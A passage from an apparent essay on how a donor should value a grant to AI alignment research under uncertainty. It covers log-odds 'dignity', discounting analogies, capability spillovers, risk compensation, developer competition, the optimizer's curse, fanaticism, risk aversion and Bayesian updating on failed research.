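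The formula gives the return per unit of quality, and a donor buys quality with money. If quality rises with the logarithm of total effort z, as it might under diminishing returns, the slope per unit of effort becomes k p(1 − p)/z. Dividing by z doesn't change the 74%, because total effort is the same under both views.

It does matter when the donor compares different deadlines. Suppose k is 1, and the field will have done 20,000 person-years of work by an early deadline or 80,000 by a late one. If the chance of success is 20% with the early deadline, it is 50% with the late one, because four times the effort means four times the odds. An extra person-year is a larger proportion of the work in the early case, so it adds about 2.6 times as much to the chance of success, even though the late case is at the steepest part of the S-curve.

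### Log odds and "dignity"

Yudkowsky puts the chance of success so low that even doubling it would leave it near zero. In 2022 he proposed judging work by how much it raises the log odds of humanity's survival, and called this quantity "dignity". Each bit of dignity doubles the odds. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that maximising log odds is the right goal, but objects that "dying with dignity" is a demotivating way to think about that goal.

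Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rejected most of Yudkowsky's empirical claims but defended log odds as the measure. He imagined a research success that cuts the risk of doom from 20% to 10%. Someone who starts with Yudkowsky's pessimism might see the same result cut the risk from 99% to 98%. The two appear to disagree about how useful the research was, but their gains in log odds are similar, at about 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits. Christiano argued that log odds separate how much a project helps to solve the problem from how likely humanity is to fail regardless, and that people may agree on the first even when they disagree on the second.

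That separation is useful for comparing alignment projects, but the donor also has to compare alignment with other causes. For that purpose, the 10-point gain is worth ten times the 1-point gain, even though each is roughly one bit.

Averaging log odds over models can also mislead a donor. If a project leaves the probability of survival equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the overall chance of survival is 0.55%, but averaging the log odds gives the equivalent of only about 0.32%. A donor maximising that average would therefore prefer a project that guarantees a 0.5% chance of survival, even though this is lower than 0.55%.

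One defence of using log odds compares it to a gambler's rule of betting a fraction of the available money. The rule makes sense when many small improvements will build on one another, even though the final aim is to maximise the probability itself. A donor can describe each step in bits, but has to convert them into probabilities before weighting the models by credence.

### Affectable worlds

Writers on AI policy make a related argument about "affectable worlds", meaning scenarios in which human choices have the most influence. The argument places views of alignment along a line:

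- Intelligence itself leads to good behaviour, so a misaligned superintelligence may be impossible.
- Misalignment is possible, but market incentives are enough to keep dangerous systems out of use.
- Markets need help from ordinary levels of concern among employees and ordinary regulation.
- Success requires special effort, and a realistic amount of it is likely to be enough.
- Alignment is so hard that only drastic limits on AI development are likely to prevent a catastrophe.

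The fourth view can dominate the calculation even if its probability is well below a half, because it is the only one in which special effort is both necessary and likely to succeed. Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, reaches a similar conclusion in *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*. The first adviser's world corresponds to Garfinkel's "bumper" scenario, the second's to the "tightrope" and the third's to the "waterfall". Garfinkel advises people working on catastrophic safety risks to act mostly as if they were on the tightrope.

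This argument for funding research is nearly true by definition, because research matters most in the worlds where it changes the outcome. The donor still has to estimate how likely those worlds are and how much $10 million would change in them. Garfinkel's categories also have no sharp boundaries. Garfinkel argues that many protections could lower the risk even if they fall far short of eliminating it, and that protections can partly substitute for one another.

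Which world a donor can affect most also depends on what the donor can fund. If alignment is out of reach, research does little, but a campaign to slow AI development might do more. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI (2024), expected policy and communications to become higher priorities than its research. With the credences in the table, a policy grant that is useless in the other three models would still beat alignment research if its slope in the out-of-reach model exceeded 0.73s. A low slope for research is therefore no reason to ignore pessimistic models when choosing between research and policy.

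### Dominance fades as spending grows

The table shows returns at one level of spending. As effort increases, the models in which alignment is easy contribute less and less to the expected return, because in those models researchers would probably have solved the problem already.

Suppose each unit of work has the same chance of solving alignment if earlier units have failed. With a success rate of λ per unit, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after x units is e<sup>−λx</sup>, and the marginal return is λe<sup>−λx</sup>. Before any work begins, a donor gives equal credence to an optimistic model with λ = 1 and a pessimistic model with λ = 0.01. Solving alignment takes one unit on average under the first model and 100 under the second. The expected marginal return is the average of the marginal returns under the two models.

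| Work done, x | Expected marginal return | Share from the optimistic model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.073 | 93% |
| 4.65 | 0.0096 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.0048 | 4% |

The two contributions are equal when e<sup>−x</sup> = 0.01e<sup>−0.01x</sup>, which gives x = ln(100)/0.99, or about 4.65. After that much work without success, the donor's credence in the optimistic model is about 1%, but the model still accounts for half the return because its success rate is 100 times higher. After more unsuccessful work than this, the pessimistic model accounts for more of the return.

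Suppose that under the optimistic model, the expected work needed for a solution is 5,000 person-years, or one unit. Dearnaley projects a total of 25,000 person-years by five years from now, which is five units. With a deadline at that point, the optimistic model supplies only about 41% of the return on extra work. But a donor who has already taken past failure into account, and still gives the models equal credence today, should exclude the 10,000 person-years already done. That leaves 15,000 to come, or three units, and the optimistic model then supplies about 84% of the return.

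For a given amount of work x, the slope λe<sup>−λx</sup> is greatest when λ = 1/x, so the model with the steepest slope is the one whose average difficulty equals the total effort. A model has far less influence if its average difficulty is a tenth of the total effort than if it is ten times the total effort. At 25,000 person-years, a model with an average difficulty of 2,500 person-years has about 0.1% of the maximum slope, while one with an average of 250,000 still has about 25%.

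This also connects the mixture to the log-uniform prior. If the donor spreads credence evenly over the logarithm of λ, from a lowest rate a to a highest rate b, the expected marginal return is approximately 1/(x ln(b/a)) when x lies well between 1/b and 1/a. This has the same form as the return from the box. Each model's return falls exponentially, but the average falls only in proportion to 1/x, because harder models account for more of the average as the returns from easier ones shrink.

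The same mathematics applies in the economics of discounting. A discount rate determines how quickly the present value of a benefit falls as the benefit moves further into the future, and nobody knows which rate will be right a century from now. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that people should average the discount factors (the present value of one future dollar under each possible rate) instead of the rates.

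For example, with equal credence in discount rates of 1% and 5%, a dollar in 100 years is worth about 37 cents today at the lower rate and 0.7 cents at the higher rate. The average is 19 cents, whereas discounting at the average rate of 3% gives 5 cents. Over longer periods the 5% scenario contributes almost nothing to the average, and the effective rate for each further year approaches 1%.

In the alignment model, work replaces time, the success rate replaces the discount rate, and the chance that the problem remains unsolved replaces the discount factor. After a long run of failure, the chance that the next unit of work succeeds therefore approaches the lowest success rate in the mixture. Weitzman allows the lowest rate to be zero, which here would mean that alignment is impossible. With any credence in that possibility, the chance that the next unit of work succeeds eventually falls towards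 zero as failures continue.

Economists disputed the discounting result because another plausible way of handling uncertain rates gave the opposite answer. In *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain*, Gollier and Weitzman (2010) found that the two methods agree once people plan their consumption optimally and adjust probabilities for risk, and that the long-run rate still falls towards its lowest possible value. The alignment version avoids this dispute because it averages probabilities of failure, not the value of money at different dates.

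### Research that speeds up AI

Everything so far assumes that research helps or does nothing. In the table of four models, the harmful model cancels about a sixth of the benefit from the others. At the same 5% credence, the total would fall to zero if the harm were about six times as steep as the benefit in the within-reach model. There are several arguments that harm could be that large, or more likely than 5%.

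The most familiar argument concerns spillovers into AI capabilities. RLHF makes models better behaved but also more useful, so critics say that alignment researchers made AI more profitable and brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, responded to this criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Christiano argues that RLHF research was worth doing because researchers need to build basic solutions before they can study harder problems, and because more ambitious methods use the same ingredients. As for the harm of speeding up AI, he argues that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at the time, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also thinks other people would have developed it, and that slowing AI by leaving it less useful risks a more sudden jump later. His wild guess is that his work on RLHF and early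 language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

Bringing the deadline forward by even a few days can erase the benefit of a small grant. If the field's total work reaches 25,000 person-years in five years and is growing at 20% a year, it will be adding about 12 person-years a day. The donor's $10 million buys 40 person-years, so if the grant's spillovers bring the deadline forward by a little over three days, the lost work cancels the gain. However, Christiano's figure of a few days was for several years of work on a method that companies now use widely.

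A commenter on the RLHF essay estimates the harm as much higher. The commenter attributes most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and compares its effect, including the race it started between Google and Microsoft, to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replies that the conversational format and easy public access mattered more, and that people would soon have discovered how capable language models were. He adds that if every important event in AI received this much credit, the effects would add up to far more than the total change in investment.

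The claim that others would have done the work anyway cannot justify the grant, because if it is true, the grant caused little benefit as well as little harm. A better defence is that a project helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, though *A note about differential technological development* and the discussion under it cast doubt on this. One commenter points out that most of the benefits to alignment lie in the future, so people can reach almost any conclusion and will tend to favour their own work. A donor can partly guard against this bias by asking someone who will not receive the money to estimate the spillover.

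### Safer systems and riskier decisions

Research can also do harm without making AI more capable, if it leads companies to deploy systems sooner. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see it and would hold back an AI system until someone solved it. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment, so researchers have less time to solve any illegible problems that remain. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value, and that the most important task is making illegible problems legible.

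In the discussion below the essay, one critic doubts that leaders would stop for visible problems. About a week after the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with its developer, xAI. If leaders ignore visible problems, solving one doesn't cause harm by bringing deployment forward. Visible problems may also usually be the important ones, in which case researchers who followed the essay's argument would move away from urgent work. The essay mentions that solving a visible problem may be a necessary step towards solving a hidden one.

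*Notes on risk compensation* describes the response of an AI company mathematically. Risk compensation means using a safer system more dangerously, as drivers may do after cars improve. In the model, outsiders do an amount of safety work S, and the company then chooses a level of capability C. AI either causes an existential catastrophe, which the company values at zero, or gives it a benefit of C + k. The constant k is the value of life without AI, compared with catastrophe. If the chance of survival is e<sup>−C/S</sup>, the company maximises:

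(C + k) e<sup>−C/S</sup>

Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k when S is greater than k. When S is smaller, the company builds nothing. If the company builds, the chance of survival is e<sup>−(1 − k/S)</sup>. When k is zero, this chance is 37% however much safety work outsiders do. When k is positive, more safety work lowers the chance. The results below use k = 1 and also cover the case where the company cannot benefit from capability above C = 3.

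| Safety work, S | Survival, no limit on C | Survival, C at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 41% | 74% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

Early safety work turns an unusable technology into a usable but dangerous one. If there is a limit to how much capability is useful, later work makes the technology safer again. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of aircraft. If they had stayed as dangerous as the first prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes, but further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight. The essay says this U-shape in safety is probably typical when benefits have a limit, but does not say how large the effect is for AI.

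In the model, the company is as free as possible to react to outsiders' safety work. If it instead commits to a level of capability before that work is done, the work directly raises the chance of survival. Real decisions probably fall between these cases. Critics of the argument add that the designers of seat belts probably gave little thought to risk compensation, and roads still became safer. A donor therefore has reason to ask whether safety currently limits deployment. If chips, electricity or demand limit it instead, companies have less room to offset a safety improvement. Misleading safety assessments by AI researchers could also encourage premature deployment.

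### Competition between developers

*Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* models the trade-off between safety and performance, and finds that competition often exaggerates compensation, though worrying compensation can occur with a single developer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related result by Fudenberg and Koh, who model two firms that share a risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely when that risk is low, but not when it is high. Research that lowers the risk could therefore remove a reason for restraint, although the lower risk is itself a benefit.

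The effect of funding on safety also depends on who receives it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising computing power for the more cautious of two AI companies often improves safety if that company is much more cautious, but can often do harm if it is only slightly more cautious. Under many assumptions, it is better to subsidise the less cautious company, because the more cautious one will give up less safety to keep pace. The result applies to companies that value performance for its own sake and value safety only because a disaster would destroy their returns. It concerns subsidies to developers, so it isn't evidence against funding independent researchers.

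*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* extends the worry to independent research. It argues that without regulation, cautious companies will adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless companies will ignore them and take the lead. A small lead could grow, because better models attract investment and help build their successors. The essay recommends moving money into policy and advocacy.

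The paper's weakest premise, by its own account, is that caution slows a company down. Customers and investors may prefer safer products, and an unsafe company may lose time to its own accidents. Some safety research also makes tests cheaper, which reduces the cost of caution. The argument is strongest for research that produces expensive safeguards that companies don't have to adopt.

Wei Dai fears research that removes a reason to delay, while the argument about reckless rivals concerns research that gives cautious companies a new reason to delay. A donor shouldn't count both harms against every project, because a reliable fix for a well-known fault carries more of the first risk and a costly new test carries more of the second.

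### Money that lowers the quality of a field

Some alignment researchers fear that a very large, poorly targeted fund, such as $100 billion a year from a government, would fill the field with projects that are about alignment only in name. Besides the money wasted on weak projects, newcomers would learn from them, good researchers would struggle to find one another, and typical researchers would set standards that reward the wrong work. Alignment has no equivalent of the clinical trials that expose failed treatments in medicine, so bad standards could last longer.

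Supporters of broader funding point to machine learning, a large and partly public field that still makes rapid progress, and to France, whose many secure public posts in mathematics have helped it win a large share of Fields Medals. Researchers in both fields can check results through experiments or proofs more easily than alignment researchers can. The argument against broader funding is therefore stronger for speculative theory than for experimental work. It is also stronger for a sudden, very large increase in funding than for the donor's $10 million, which would not change the field's standards much.

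### Where the harm falls

Several of these mechanisms are most damaging when alignment is very hard and decision-makers don't realise it. In that case, research may be good enough to make a system look ready for release but too weak to prevent a catastrophe. The donor should then change the slope of the out-of-reach model instead of only raising the 5% credence in a separate harmful model.

If research in the out-of-reach model has a slope of −s/5 instead of s/50, the total in the table falls from 0.257s to 0.18s. The total reaches zero when that slope is about −0.71s, meaning research does roughly 70% as much harm in hopeless cases as it does good in the cases it can decide. Near that point, the third adviser's view affects the decision again, because the donor can no longer treat research in a hopeless world as merely wasted.

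## Reasons not to let the most favourable model decide

In the table of four models, nearly all of the gift's expected value came from a model that the donor thinks is probably wrong. The donor might object to acting on that result because the estimate may be too high, or might accept the estimate but deny that expected value should settle the choice.

### The winning estimate is usually too high

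Suppose a donor compares ten possible gifts using estimates that are right on average but contain random errors. The gift with the highest estimate probably owes part of its lead to a lucky error, so it will usually turn out worse than expected. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. If all ten gifts are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate exceeds the gift's true value by 1.54σ on average. With three gifts, the average excess is 0.85σ.

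The excess is smaller when the gifts really differ, because luck is then less likely to determine which one ranks first. In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of the estimation error apart. The best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22.

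The optimiser's curse does more damage when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator choosing among 30 projects, half of them speculative. True effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars for both kinds of project. Errors had a standard deviation of 50 for the well-evidenced projects and 200 for the speculative ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, usually wrongly. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate among all 30.

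A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worries that the curse affects donors who compare AI safety research, whose value is very uncertain, with cash transfers, whose short-term benefits are much better known. titotal's simulation assumes that both kinds of project have the same spread of true effects. If alignment projects differ more in value than cash transfers do, a high estimate for one of them is more believable than it would be in the simulation.

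The curse arises when the donor compares the credence-weighted average with similar figures for nine other causes and funds the cause with the highest figure, or tries several versions of the within-reach model and keeps the one with the steepest slope. Averaging over models by credence doesn't itself cause the curse, because the donor isn't selecting a winner.

### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a belief about the value of such gifts before seeing the estimate. If true values and errors are both normally distributed:

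Adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = (spread of true values)² / ((spread of true values)² + (error)²)

The spread and the error are standard deviations. Suppose the donor believes that gifts return 1 per dollar on average, with a spread of 1, and estimates that one gift returns 10, with an error of 3. The weight w is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the adjusted value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The $10 million alignment gift has an estimated value of $51 million, or 5.1 per dollar. With the same prior and error, its adjusted value would be 1.4 per dollar.

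Shrinkage can also raise an estimate. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to American public programmes, including two education tax credits. The raw data implied that each dollar of programme cost was worth about minus $43 to recipients, with a standard deviation of about $35. Shrinkage raised this to about plus $1. A donor whose rough estimate puts the value of alignment research near zero should likewise raise that estimate towards the prior.

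Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used the same formula to argue against choosing charities by explicit expected-value calculations. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) considers an estimate X so rough that its error is also X. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Karnofsky adds that donors who take such estimates literally give charities a reason to announce ambitious goals and hide evidence of modest results.

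These results depend heavily on the shape of the prior. Under a normal prior with a mean and spread of 1, a return of 10 is nine standard deviations above the mean and practically impossible. But a few gifts may do far more good than most, and a log-normal prior allows for this with its long upper tail. With the same mean and spread, it gives returns above 10 a probability of about 1 in 1,400. With this prior and errors proportional to the true value, an estimate of 10 shrinks only to 7.8 if the typical error is 30%. If the typical error is a factor of three, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 2.3 and an estimate of 100 shrinks to 5.4.

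A long tail therefore reduces shrinkage much more for a precise estimate than for a rough one, but a higher estimate still leads to a higher expected value after shrinkage. Estimates for alignment research are rough, so the donor should expect to shrink a high one substantially without treating it as worthless.

Choosing the prior is the hardest part in practice. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reduced the bias in estimates from experiments at Meta, where data from other experiments can supply the prior. Alignment funders have no comparable record of grants with measured effects on the chance of success.

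A donor can also correct for the same error twice. titotal reports that GiveWell already multiplies the estimated income gains from deworming by 0.13 because they rest almost entirely on follow-ups to one experiment. Adding a full correction for the curse would count part of that doubt twice. The log-uniform prior on difficulty also already includes the possibility that alignment is very hard, so the donor should shrink the uncertain inputs, such as the total work done by the deadline, without penalising the result again for that difficulty.

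### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

Even a correctly adjusted estimate may depend on a tiny chance of a vast benefit. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day support infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Fanaticism is the principle that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble with that probability better than the certain benefit.

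Many people find fanaticism absurd, but rejecting it also has serious drawbacks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if he can cut the probability of getting them by 0.1%. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 trades the person has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of living past that night.

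Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for valuing such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness, which is close to Wilkinson's fanaticism, accepts an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize in place of any certain benefit.
- Timidity allows someone to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- Non-transitivity allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

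One way to be timid is to set an upper limit on the total value of the world. The value of extra happy lives then depends on how close the world already is to the limit, so a donor choosing between two charities might first have to find out how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds such consequences harder to accept than fanaticism, and also argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

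Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every guaranteed finite one. The arguments from remote events are still disputed. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines them, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends one of them against later objections from Russell and others.

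The donor's credences about tractability don't depend on how the dispute over multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs ends. A 10 to 50% credence that research can decide the outcome is an ordinary probability, and people insure against much less likely events. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a reply to the journalist Dylan Matthews, agrees that multiplying a minuscule probability by 10<sup>54</sup> future lives is a shaky argument, but adds that people concerned about AI risk rarely use that argument and don't need it.

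*Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* raises the concern that reasoning from an unlikely but favourable model could support many conflicting actions. This is a serious problem for models with a credence of 1 in 100,000, because a donor can invent thousands of them. But at most three rival models can each have a credence of 30%, so the donor can examine them all.

A donor's credence in the within-reach model may still be unreliable, because it may be easy to adjust for effect. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* discusses the physicist Enrico Fermi, who put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10%. The essay argues that Fermi had no physical grounds for so low a figure, and suggests that he would have said 1% if he had foreseen his colleague Isidor Rabi's reply that 10% was far from negligible.

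Fanaticism can also come from the value placed on success. The earlier example values a percentage point increase in the chance of success at $10 billion. Suppose the donor has a 0.1% credence in a moral theory that makes it worth a million times more. That theory then contributes about 1,000 times as much expected value as all the others combined. This could make alignment beat almost any other cause, though it doesn't change how the models of difficulty compare. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who average over moral theories this way become reckless if they have any credence at all in recklessness.

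With the credences in the table, a $10 million gift raises the chance of success by about 1 in 20,000, and a $1,000 gift by about 1 in 200 million. A rule of ignoring very small probabilities might therefore exclude 10,000 separate gifts of $1,000 but allow one $10 million grant, though the total is the same. A donor can avoid this by judging the combined effect of everyone's gifts before dividing it among the givers. According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for trying to improve the distant future.

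### Stacking convenient assumptions

A donor can start with reasonable probabilities and still end up planning for a very unlikely world. Yudkowsky warns that people facing bad odds tend to assume they live in a world where their plan could work, and then make another such assumption. A reader commenting on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recalls Yudkowsky saying that people can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea, and adds that after a couple of such steps they are living in a fantasy world.

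A plan may assume that alignment is within reach, the deadline is at least five years away, today's methods will work on much more capable systems, companies will adopt the results, and rivals will not undercut those companies. If each assumption independently has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. If any of them fails, the plan may be useless or harmful.

The mixture calculation allows for this, as long as the donor multiplies all the probabilities. Suppose a specialised project produces 10 units of benefit if all five assumptions hold and nothing otherwise, while a more robust project produces 1 unit whenever alignment is within reach. If the probabilities of those conditions are about 3.1% and 50%, the robust project is better, with an expected benefit of 0.5 units against 0.31. A donor who takes all five assumptions as true would compare 10 units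 with 1 and choose the specialised project.

The assumptions may not be independent. If each of the last four is 80% likely given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five rises to 20%. The specialised project is then worth 2 units and becomes the better choice. The donor therefore has to estimate how likely each assumption is given the ones before it.

*Don't die with dignity* argues that any successful plan probably needs several things to go right, so it is reasonable to work on one of them even when the others will probably fail. If a plan has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, raising one step to 60% lifts the overall chance from 3.125% to 3.75%. A donor who counted that gain as 10 percentage points would overstate it sixteenfold.

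The phrase "play to your outs" comes from card games, where a losing player plans around the few draws that could still win. Readers of the essay object that card players can work out what those draws are, but nobody knows all the ways alignment might succeed. Someone who wrongly believes only one route remains may take drastic and harmful steps to pursue it. The objection is weaker against ordinary research grants than against risky attempts to delay AI.

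### Aversion to risk, ambiguity and making no difference

Some donors reject maximising expected value even when all the probabilities are sound. Suppose a donor can pay either for bednets that will certainly prevent 1,000 deaths, or for research that will prevent a disaster that has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 20,000 people. The research prevents more deaths in expectation (2,000), but the donor's attitude to uncertainty can change which option they choose.

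| Donor's attitude | Method of scoring | Bednets | Research | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | expected lives saved | 1,000 | 2,000 | research |
| Averse to risk | average square root of lives saved | 31.6 | 14.1 | bednets |
| Averse to ambiguity | expected lives saved if the chance of disaster is at the bottom of a 1–19% range | 1,000 | 200 | bednets |
| Averse to making no difference | expected lives saved, minus 1,200 times the chance of saving nobody | 1,000 | 920 | bednets |

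Risk aversion means valuing each additional life saved less than the one before. Ambiguity aversion means giving extra weight to the worst plausible probabilities when nobody knows the right ones. Aversion to making no difference means disliking the 90% chance that the research turns out to be unnecessary.

These scores measure the effect of the gift, but a donor may care more about how many people die in total. If the donor buys bednets, there is a 10% chance that 20,000 people die in the disaster. If the donor funds research, 1,000 people die of malaria for certain and nobody dies in the disaster. Research is then the less risky choice, like buying insurance. If the disaster had only a 4% chance of happening, a risk-neutral donor would choose bednets, but one averse enough to large disasters would still choose research.

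Ambiguity aversion can reverse in the same way. Measured by total deaths, the worst plausible case is a 19% chance of disaster. In that case, expected deaths are 3,800 if the donor buys bednets and 1,000 if the donor funds research.

Alignment research is less like insurance because it may fail when people need it most. If the research in the example prevents the disaster only half the time, both gifts leave 2,000 expected deaths, and a donor averse to large disasters still prefers research because it halves the chance of one. But if it is unclear whether the research works at all, a donor who assumes the worst will choose bednets. The disagreement between the second and third advisers is closer to this case, so ambiguity aversion is a stronger objection to alignment research than risk aversion. Information about tractability could reduce the ambiguity.

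Aversion to making no difference is harder to justify, because the people at risk gain nothing from the donor's confidence of having helped. *On expected utility, part 2* considers a choice between saving one life for certain and having a 1% chance of saving 1,000. It argues that the gamble can be worth taking even though it will probably fail, because the possible benefit is large enough. But it says that expected utility theory only requires choices to be consistent and doesn't determine which risks are worth taking.

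Alignment donors can't rely on their gambles evening out among themselves, because if alignment is out of reach, nearly all their gifts fail together. Supporters of expected value often point out that gambles even out over many decisions, but that depends on the gambles being largely independent. If 1,000 donors faced unrelated disasters with the same odds, funding research would almost certainly save about 2 million lives, compared with 1 million from bednets.

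### Dividing money among worldviews

Many funders divide their money among worldviews, sets of beliefs about evidence and values that favour different causes. Diminishing returns alone can justify this. Suppose the alignment field spends $1 billion a year, the next dollar produces 3 units of value, and this return falls in inverse proportion to the field's total spending. Another cause produces 2 units per dollar at any scale. A funder with $2 billion should give alignment $500 million, which lowers its return to 2, and give the remaining $1.5 billion to the other cause. A donor with $10 million would lower the alignment return only to 2.97, and so should give the full amount to alignment.

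The same reasoning applies within alignment. One heuristic divides research in proportion to the probability of each level of difficulty. If there is a 75% chance that alignment is hard, a 20% chance that it is easier but still needs work, and a 5% chance that it is solved anyway, 75% of research goes to the hard case. Logarithmic returns support a similar split. Suppose each project helps in only one case, and the chance of success in that case rises with the logarithm of spending x. The expected marginal return is then proportional to p/x, where p is the probability of that case. The overall chance of success is highest when p/x is equal across cases, so spending should be proportional to probability.

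This leaves nothing for the solved-anyway case and changes the split between the other two to 79% for the harder case and 21% for the easier one. It also assumes that a 1% increase in work helps equally in both. If it helps four times as much in the easier case, the weights become 75 for the harder case and 80 for the easier one, so slightly more than half the money goes to the easier case. A small donor should usually give the whole gift to whichever case the field has funded least relative to these shares.

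When returns barely diminish, a donor needs a reason beyond expected value to divide the money. Suppose the donor expects $5.10 of value per dollar from alignment and $3 from another cause. Giving all $10 million to alignment produces $51 million in expected value. If the donor instead gives alignment 30% of the budget, to match a 30% credence in the within-reach model, and the rest to the other cause, the total is about $36 million. Any reason for this split has to justify giving up about $15 million in expected value.

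One possible principle is a bargain in which each worldview controls part of the budget. This is attractive when worldviews have no common unit of value, as when a donor has to compare animal suffering with human survival. Another principle is "cluster thinking", which limits how much any one line of argument can affect a decision. A passage quoted in the discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you* gives the example of an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty. Cluster thinking would give this argument no more weight than an argument that animal welfare is ten times as promising.

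Limiting any one model's influence protects a donor against a badly mistaken estimate, but it gives up most of the benefit if the estimate is right. Cluster thinking, which sets such a limit, is meant as a practical approximation to an ideal way of combining beliefs. The donor also has to decide which views count as separate. If every worldview gets an equal share, counting concern about AI catastrophe and concern for future generations as two worldviews instead of one could double the money for alignment without any new evidence that alignment research works.

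## What unsuccessful work reveals about tractability

The donor's credences should change as the field spends money. If thousands of person-years of work leave alignment unsolved, that is some evidence that nobody can solve it. The strength of that evidence depends on how soon researchers would have succeeded if a solution were possible.

### Updating on failure

Suppose the donor thinks alignment is solvable with probability p. If it is, work succeeds at a constant rate λ, as in the earlier optimistic and pessimistic models, and effort t fails with probability e<sup>−λt</sup>. So the probability that alignment is solvable but still unsolved after effort t is pe<sup>−λt</sup>, and the probability that it is unsolvable is 1 − p. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, gives:

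Belief after effort t without success = pe<sup>−λt</sup> / (pe<sup>−λt</sup> + 1 − p)

λt is the amount of work done divided by the average amount that a solvable problem would need. If the work has not succeeded, a 50% initial probability that the problem is solvable falls to 27% when λt is 1 and to 12% when λt is 2.

Dearnaley put alignment work to date at about 10,000 person-years. A donor who began 50% confident that alignment can be solved should now be 12% confident if a solution would take 5,000 person-years on average, and 45% confident if it would take 50,000. If it would take as much work as rocketry did, 3.5 million person-years, the donor's confidence should hardly have changed. A donor who always expected the problem to be very hard therefore learns almost nothing from the lack of a solution so far.

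In this model, the chance that the next unit of work succeeds is λ times the belief, so it falls with every failure. This holds only if failed work leaves the remaining options unchanged. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes someone looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. If a research agenda is a short list of distinct ideas, of which one may work, each failure likewise makes the next idea more worth trying but the whole agenda less likely to succeed.

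### When to stop

Economists study this choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. The standard model comes from Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. A safe option pays a known income s. A risky option pays nothing if it is bad, and an average income g if it is good, but only after a random delay. The longer the player waits without a payment, the less likely it is that the risky option is good. In the working paper, Cripps, Keller and Rady (2003) show that a lone player should give up when the belief falls to:

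Cut-off belief = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

Here μ is the player's discount rate divided by λ. If μ is 1 and a good risky option yields twice as much as the safe one, the cut-off is one third. A player who ignored the value of learning would stop sooner, at one half.

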